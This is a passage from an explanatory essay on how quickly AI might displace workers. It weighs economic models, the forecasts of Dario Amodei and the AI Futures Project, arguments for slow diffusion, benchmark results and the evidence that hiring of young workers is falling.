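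Robots and conventional software also affected clusters of similar occupations, but they spread gradually. Fan estimates that workers changing occupation have absorbed about two-thirds of the resulting shift in demand since 1985. If AI reached the same scale by 2030, he estimates that such moves would absorb less than a third of the shift at first and another third over the next two decades. Until workers moved, pay in the affected occupations would fall sharply compared with pay elsewhere.

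Fan's estimates concern relative pay, so they don't rule out rising wages for everyone. Some evidence also suggests that office workers are well placed to change occupations. Fan finds that cognitive skills transfer between occupations more easily than manual ones. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) cites a study by Manning and Aguirre in which many of the workers most exposed to AI also had a high capacity to adapt to job loss.

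Workers in Fan's model can't learn new skills. Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, let workers learn on the job and change occupation at a cost, and their results are much more hopeful. They estimated their model from a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979. Although AI arrives suddenly in the model, current workers in the moderate scenario gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45 per cent rise in lifetime wages. The gains vary most among older workers, some of whom have invested in the wrong skills. Once the economy has adjusted, average wages are 28 per cent higher, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th is 24 per cent lower.

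Inequality falls because AI makes many tasks easier, which opens better-paid occupations to people who lacked the skills for them. If so, AI would reduce skill specificity, whereas computers drew workers towards jobs that were hard to enter.

However, everyone in this model who wants a job gets one, so nobody becomes discouraged while waiting for work. When Althoff and Reichardt include the cost of adopting AI, inequality still falls by 15 per cent, but the average wage gain shrinks from 28 per cent to 0.3 per cent. In their scenarios for slow and rapid AI progress, the wage ratio falls by 13 and 33 per cent respectively. Those scenarios differ in how much AI can do, so they don't isolate the effect of reaching the same level of AI capability sooner.

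### Speeding up adjustment

If AI makes jobs easier to learn, workers could adjust faster as displacement speeds up. A clerk with a good AI assistant might become productive in a new occupation in months instead of years. But people can also learn less when the work is easier. Althoff and Reichardt cite an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which using AI slowed the learning of new skills, and average skill levels fall in their own model. Workers might therefore enter a new occupation quickly but be less prepared to leave it if AI took over that work too.

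Governments could also expand retraining. If 10 per cent of displaced workers give up each year and 20 per cent find new work, a third eventually give up. If 40 per cent found work each year instead, only a fifth would eventually give up. Such an improvement is conceivable, since Levy Yeyati considers 20 to 50 per cent a year realistic. He concludes that a country with better retraining can withstand faster adoption, and should build the capacity before displacement peaks. American high schools were ready in time for the tractor, but largely by luck. The poor record of federal retraining suggests that spending more on existing programmes would not be enough.

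Firms can help by retraining their own staff, who then don't have to look for work elsewhere. In a New York Fed survey that Ahn and Carollo cite, firms were more likely to retrain workers in AI-exposed occupations than to lay them off. That is encouraging, but retraining is easier while most of a person's job still exists, and AT&T's operators lost almost all of their work.

Retraining also works only if there are jobs to move into. Esposito and Zhang report that job titles that had appeared in the previous decade made up about 4 per cent of American work in 1990 and about 11 per cent in 2000. If AI eventually took over 30 per cent of jobs at k = 0.5, it would displace 11 per cent of the workforce in about three years at the peak. New kinds of work would have to appear several times faster than in the 1990s to absorb that many people, unless existing occupations grew as quickly as secretarial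 work did after telephone operators lost their jobs.

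## How fast AI is displacing workers, and how fast it might

AI has not yet displaced enough workers to show up in the national figures. American unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, down from 4.5 per cent a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The premise that AI will displace workers in many occupations within years therefore rests on forecasts, the best known of which come from people who build AI or study its progress.

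### The fast forecasts

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in an interview that AI could, in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, "wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to 10–20 per cent within one to five years. Axios reported that he and others feared employers would stop opening new positions, then stop filling vacancies, and then replace existing staff.

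The American labour force is now 170.5 million, so 10 per cent unemployment would mean 17 million people out of work, compared with 6.9 million today. Unemployment would have to rise by about 2.9 million people a year, or 1.7 per cent of the labour force, to reach that level by May 2030, when Amodei's five years end. That is about four times the rate at which farming lost workers in the 1950s, and it doesn't count people who lose a job and find another.

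Amodei repeated the forecast in a long essay in January 2026. He again gave a range of one to five years, which moved the latest date to January 2031. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, judged the essay more valuable for its remedies than its warnings.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) accepts that people who left farms found work in factories and later in offices, but he gives four reasons why AI may be different. AI is improving much faster than earlier technologies did. It covers so much mental work that displaced workers will find fewer similar jobs to move to. It tends to master simpler work before harder work, so it may shut out people of lower general ability, who can't easily retrain for work AI can't do. And developers quickly fix whatever a model does badly, whereas earlier machines had lasting weaknesses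 that left work for people.

The last reason matters a lot for timing, because those gaps keep people employed in partly automated jobs. Amodei thinks slow adoption by large companies will only delay job losses, since start-ups can help those companies use AI or take their customers.

Amodei sounded more hopeful in May 2026. He said that if AI automates 90 per cent of a job, the remaining 10 per cent can expand to fill people's time and make them about ten times as productive. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he invoked the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. But if each worker produces ten times as much, an occupation keeps all its jobs only if customers buy ten times as much. Demand might grow that much for software, but probably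 not for tax returns.

Amodei also said that AI "is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that the strain could cause a "big disruption". In June he wrote that the disruption could be much larger and longer-lasting than in the past, and he proposed incentives for firms to slow displacement, according to *Anthropic pledges $200 million to research AI's economic impact* (Huamani, 2026). So he doesn't seem to have withdrawn the forecast. He has a commercial interest in people believing that AI is powerful, but his interest in telling them it will take their jobs is less obvious.

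Anthropic's economists treat mass unemployment as an extreme case. In September 2026 they published a model of the American economy with three scenarios for 2030. The GDP comparisons below use figures from *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026), and the rest comes from a Chinese account, *Anthropic又发文：AI时代的经济会是什么样子？* (鲍, 2026).

| Scenario | AI's role in knowledge work | GDP in January 2030, compared with no AI | Effect on workers |
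|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | Effect on the economy similar to the internet's | 2% higher | Hard to see in national figures |
| Substantial | Able to do half of it, but not fully adopted | 8% higher | Knowledge workers' pay stagnates, others gain |
| Extreme | Does nearly all of it without help | 32% higher | Unemployment higher than in a typical recession |

The extreme scenario generally requires both self-improving AI and rapid adoption. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks self-improving AI is close. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will "likely arrive at some point in 2027", assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "AIs that can automate all white-collar work" will arrive before 2028.

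The forecasters' main evidence is an estimate by METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities. METR thinks Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, mostly because AI is helping, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Under the forecasters' own models, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by that month had been less than 4 per cent.

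The group's earlier forecasts ran somewhat ahead of events. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had been about 65 per cent as fast as in their best-known scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. More importantly for workers, the new forecast gives a date by which AI could do the work but no estimate of when employers would hand it over.

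### The case for slow diffusion

New technologies have never spread fast enough to leave large numbers of people unemployed for a long time, according to The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026). The magazine cites the economist Robert Gordon's finding that output per person in the world's leading economy has never grown faster than about 2.5 per cent a year since 1300. In 1830, more than 40 years after James Watt improved the steam engine, Britain's total steam power was about 160,000 horsepower, roughly that of 1,000 modern cars.

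This history is more reassuring about whole economies than about particular occupations. The Economist writes that the farm workforce took generations to decline after the tractor arrived, but the number of American farm workers fell by more than half between 1950 and 1970. Jobs can also disappear quickly while national output grows slowly, as American manufacturing jobs did in the 2000s. None of the earlier technologies could do most kinds of mental work, so they are a weak guide to the extreme scenario. The Economist accepts that something unprecedented could still happen.

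In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI might also spread slowly, because organisations have to change their procedures, rules and habits before a new tool makes much difference, and safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. They also warn against measuring adoption only by the number of users. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

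Martha Gimbel, who runs the Budget Lab, a policy research centre at Yale, draws a similar lesson from computers. They took nearly a decade after going on sale to become common in offices, and longer to change how offices worked.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, sees the same obstacle inside companies. AI is much more useful when it has a firm's data and background information, but large firms often keep these behind internal barriers. He said at Harvard in September 2026 that they have to pay to reorganise before they gain much, according to another Chinese report, *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (赵, 2026). Economists call this pattern a J-curve because the costs come first and the gains later. This pattern accounts for a delay, but displacement could then speed up sharply if many firms finished reorganising at about the same time.

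### Steam engine or tractor?

Deming's *What steam power and generative AI have in common* relies partly on figures that are now out of date. In early trials, ChatGPT and similar tools made people 20 to 25 per cent more productive at tasks such as coding, writing and customer service. Deming asked whether ChatGPT could make a competent professional four times more productive in any job, as mechanisation had done for farm workers.

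AI can now greatly speed up some programming work. According to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026), GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of new code. One engineer led most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated that it would once have taken a team a year or two. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving a program of about 535,000 lines to another programming language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI. Rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do.

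The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, covers a wider range of work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as what a human professional delivered. The best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects when the index began. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 model succeeded on 41.3 per cent.

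Deming's point about reliability has held up better. A company whose AI fails at three projects in five still needs people who can do them, much as farmers with steam threshers still needed horses. According to *Anthropic：AI没有导致失业率的增加* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, McCrory has found no American occupation in which Claude systematically does every task, because each includes something like face-to-face contact, coordination or physical work. But AI improved by almost 39 percentage points in about a year, far faster than farm steam engines did.

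### Gradual progress and sudden replacement

Workers would have more warning if AI improved gradually at most tasks than if it suddenly mastered large groups of them. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* tests which pattern holds by checking how steeply AI's success rate falls as tasks get longer. If it fell steeply, each improvement would bring a new group of longer tasks within reach almost at once.

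AI succeeded at about 60 per cent of tasks overall, and making a task ten times as long lowered the success rate by only about 7 percentage points. Between mid-2024 and late 2025, leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60 to over 70 per cent. If that pace continued, they would succeed at 88 to 97 per cent of the tasks by 2030, at a quality just good enough to use without edits.

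The same data imply that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This reflects gradual improvement rather than a sudden surge, because doubling a task's length lowers the success rate by only about 2 points. Success rates have been rising by 8 to 10 points a year, so a 2-point gain takes two or three months.

The tests covered text-based tasks one at a time, whereas a job combines many tasks. Suppose a piece of work involves ten tasks, AI must get all ten right without help, and its errors are independent. With a 70 per cent success rate on each task, AI would complete the work about 3 per cent of the time. At 88 per cent this rises to 28 per cent, and at 97 per cent to 74 per cent. So even if AI improves gradually at single tasks, its ability to replace a worker could emerge fairly suddenly. Having people check and correct its work would make the change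 more gradual, since AI would be useful long before it could work alone.

### What the job figures show

Hiring in the United States is weak, but not clearly because of AI. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, after adding an average of 67,000 a month over the previous year. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) linked the slowdown to high interest rates and inflation. Unemployment among people aged 25 and over with a degree fell from 2.9 to 2.4 per cent over the year, which would be surprising if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale.

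The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. Over the year to November, the number of unemployed people fell by about 900,000 even though employment also fell slightly, because the labour force shrank by about a million. In Levy Yeyati's model, lasting harm from fast displacement would appear as this kind of fall in the labour force. However, the share of people in the labour force has barely changed since January, and an ageing population tends to lower it anyway. Only 328,000 people who wanted a job and had looked for one in the past year had stopped looking because they believed there was none for them.

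Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that McCrory wrote in July 2026 that he saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market. He and his colleague Maxim Massenkoff had found that unemployment had not risen faster in jobs whose tasks people often automate with Claude than in other jobs. Advertised software engineering jobs had been recovering since May 2025. However, McCrory expected his judgement to hold for only 12 months, and only about a fifth of American firms were using AI at the time.

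In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel and colleagues at the Budget Lab measured how much the mix of occupations shifted in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They compared this with the shifts in similar periods that began in 1984, for computers, and 1996, for the internet. The recent shift was about one percentage point larger than the shift in the internet period, but it began before ChatGPT's release. Like Deming's churn measure, this comparison would miss a change in who holds the jobs within an occupation.

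### The youngest workers

The strongest evidence that AI is already reducing employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, an organiser of "We Must Act Now", studied these workers with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). They used monthly records for millions of American workers from ADP, the country's largest payroll company, and ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do.

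Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to the least exposed ones. The comparison allowed for anything that affected all of a firm's staff equally, such as falling sales. Employment of older workers in the most exposed occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

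Employers could have cut junior hiring for reasons other than AI. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and interest rates began rising several months before ChatGPT's release. The researchers found a similar pattern when they left technology firms out, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule out other causes. Firms may put off hiring juniors in particular when the economy is uncertain. McCrory notes that the labour market has cooled more since 2022 than in any other period without a recession, and that young people suffer first when firms neither hire nor fire much. The Economist adds that American graduates were struggling before ChatGPT appeared.

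Even if AI caused the whole decline, the national figures could still show little change. In an occupation with 40-year careers and evenly spread ages, workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of the total, so losing 16 per cent of them shrinks the occupation by only 1.6 per cent. The Stanford result is therefore compatible with the Budget Lab's and with McCrory's finding on unemployment.

Young people could leave farming most easily, and they usually had somewhere better to go. When AI reduces hiring, young people are the first to lose out, and many have already paid for an education meant to lead to those jobs. They can still change careers more easily than a 50-year-old, but they lack the early experience that would make them worth hiring elsewhere.

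### Slow spread or delayed fall

A cut in junior hiring fits both a slow decline through attrition and the first stage of the fast decline that Amodei fears. If firms began laying off experienced workers in exposed occupations while overall demand was healthy, that would suggest the fast decline, because attrition alone would no longer explain the job losses. McCrory is watching for unemployment to rise faster in those occupations than in others. He thinks AI now mostly makes skilled people more productive, and he would also change his mind if human expertise started to add less value when people work with AI agents.

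The pace of adoption should give an earlier warning. On the S-shaped curve in Levy Yeyati's model, fast and slow adoption both begin with small yearly gains. When AI does 2 per cent of the work it will eventually take over, its share grows by 1 percentage point a year on the fast curve (k = 0.5) and 0.3 points on the slow one (k = 0.15). Once it does 20 per cent, the yearly gains are 8 points and 2.4 points. Reaching 80 per cent would then take between five and six years on the fast curve, but more than 18 on the slow one. Surveys that count firms using AI for anything at all can't show which curve applies. Researchers would need to measure how much work AI does without a person, and how quickly that amount grows.

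The Economist suggests watching for heavy job losses in many industries, and for output per person growing faster than Gordon's 2.5 per cent while real wages stay weak and profits jump. It also expects any large disruption to arrive in a recession, because almost all the routine jobs America has lost disappeared during downturns. Firms that now keep experienced staff while they experiment with AI would then have a strong reason to cut costs. If they refilled few of the jobs they cut when demand recovered, the calm of 2026 would look like a delay in displacement, whereas refilling most of them would make the case for slow diffusion much stronger.
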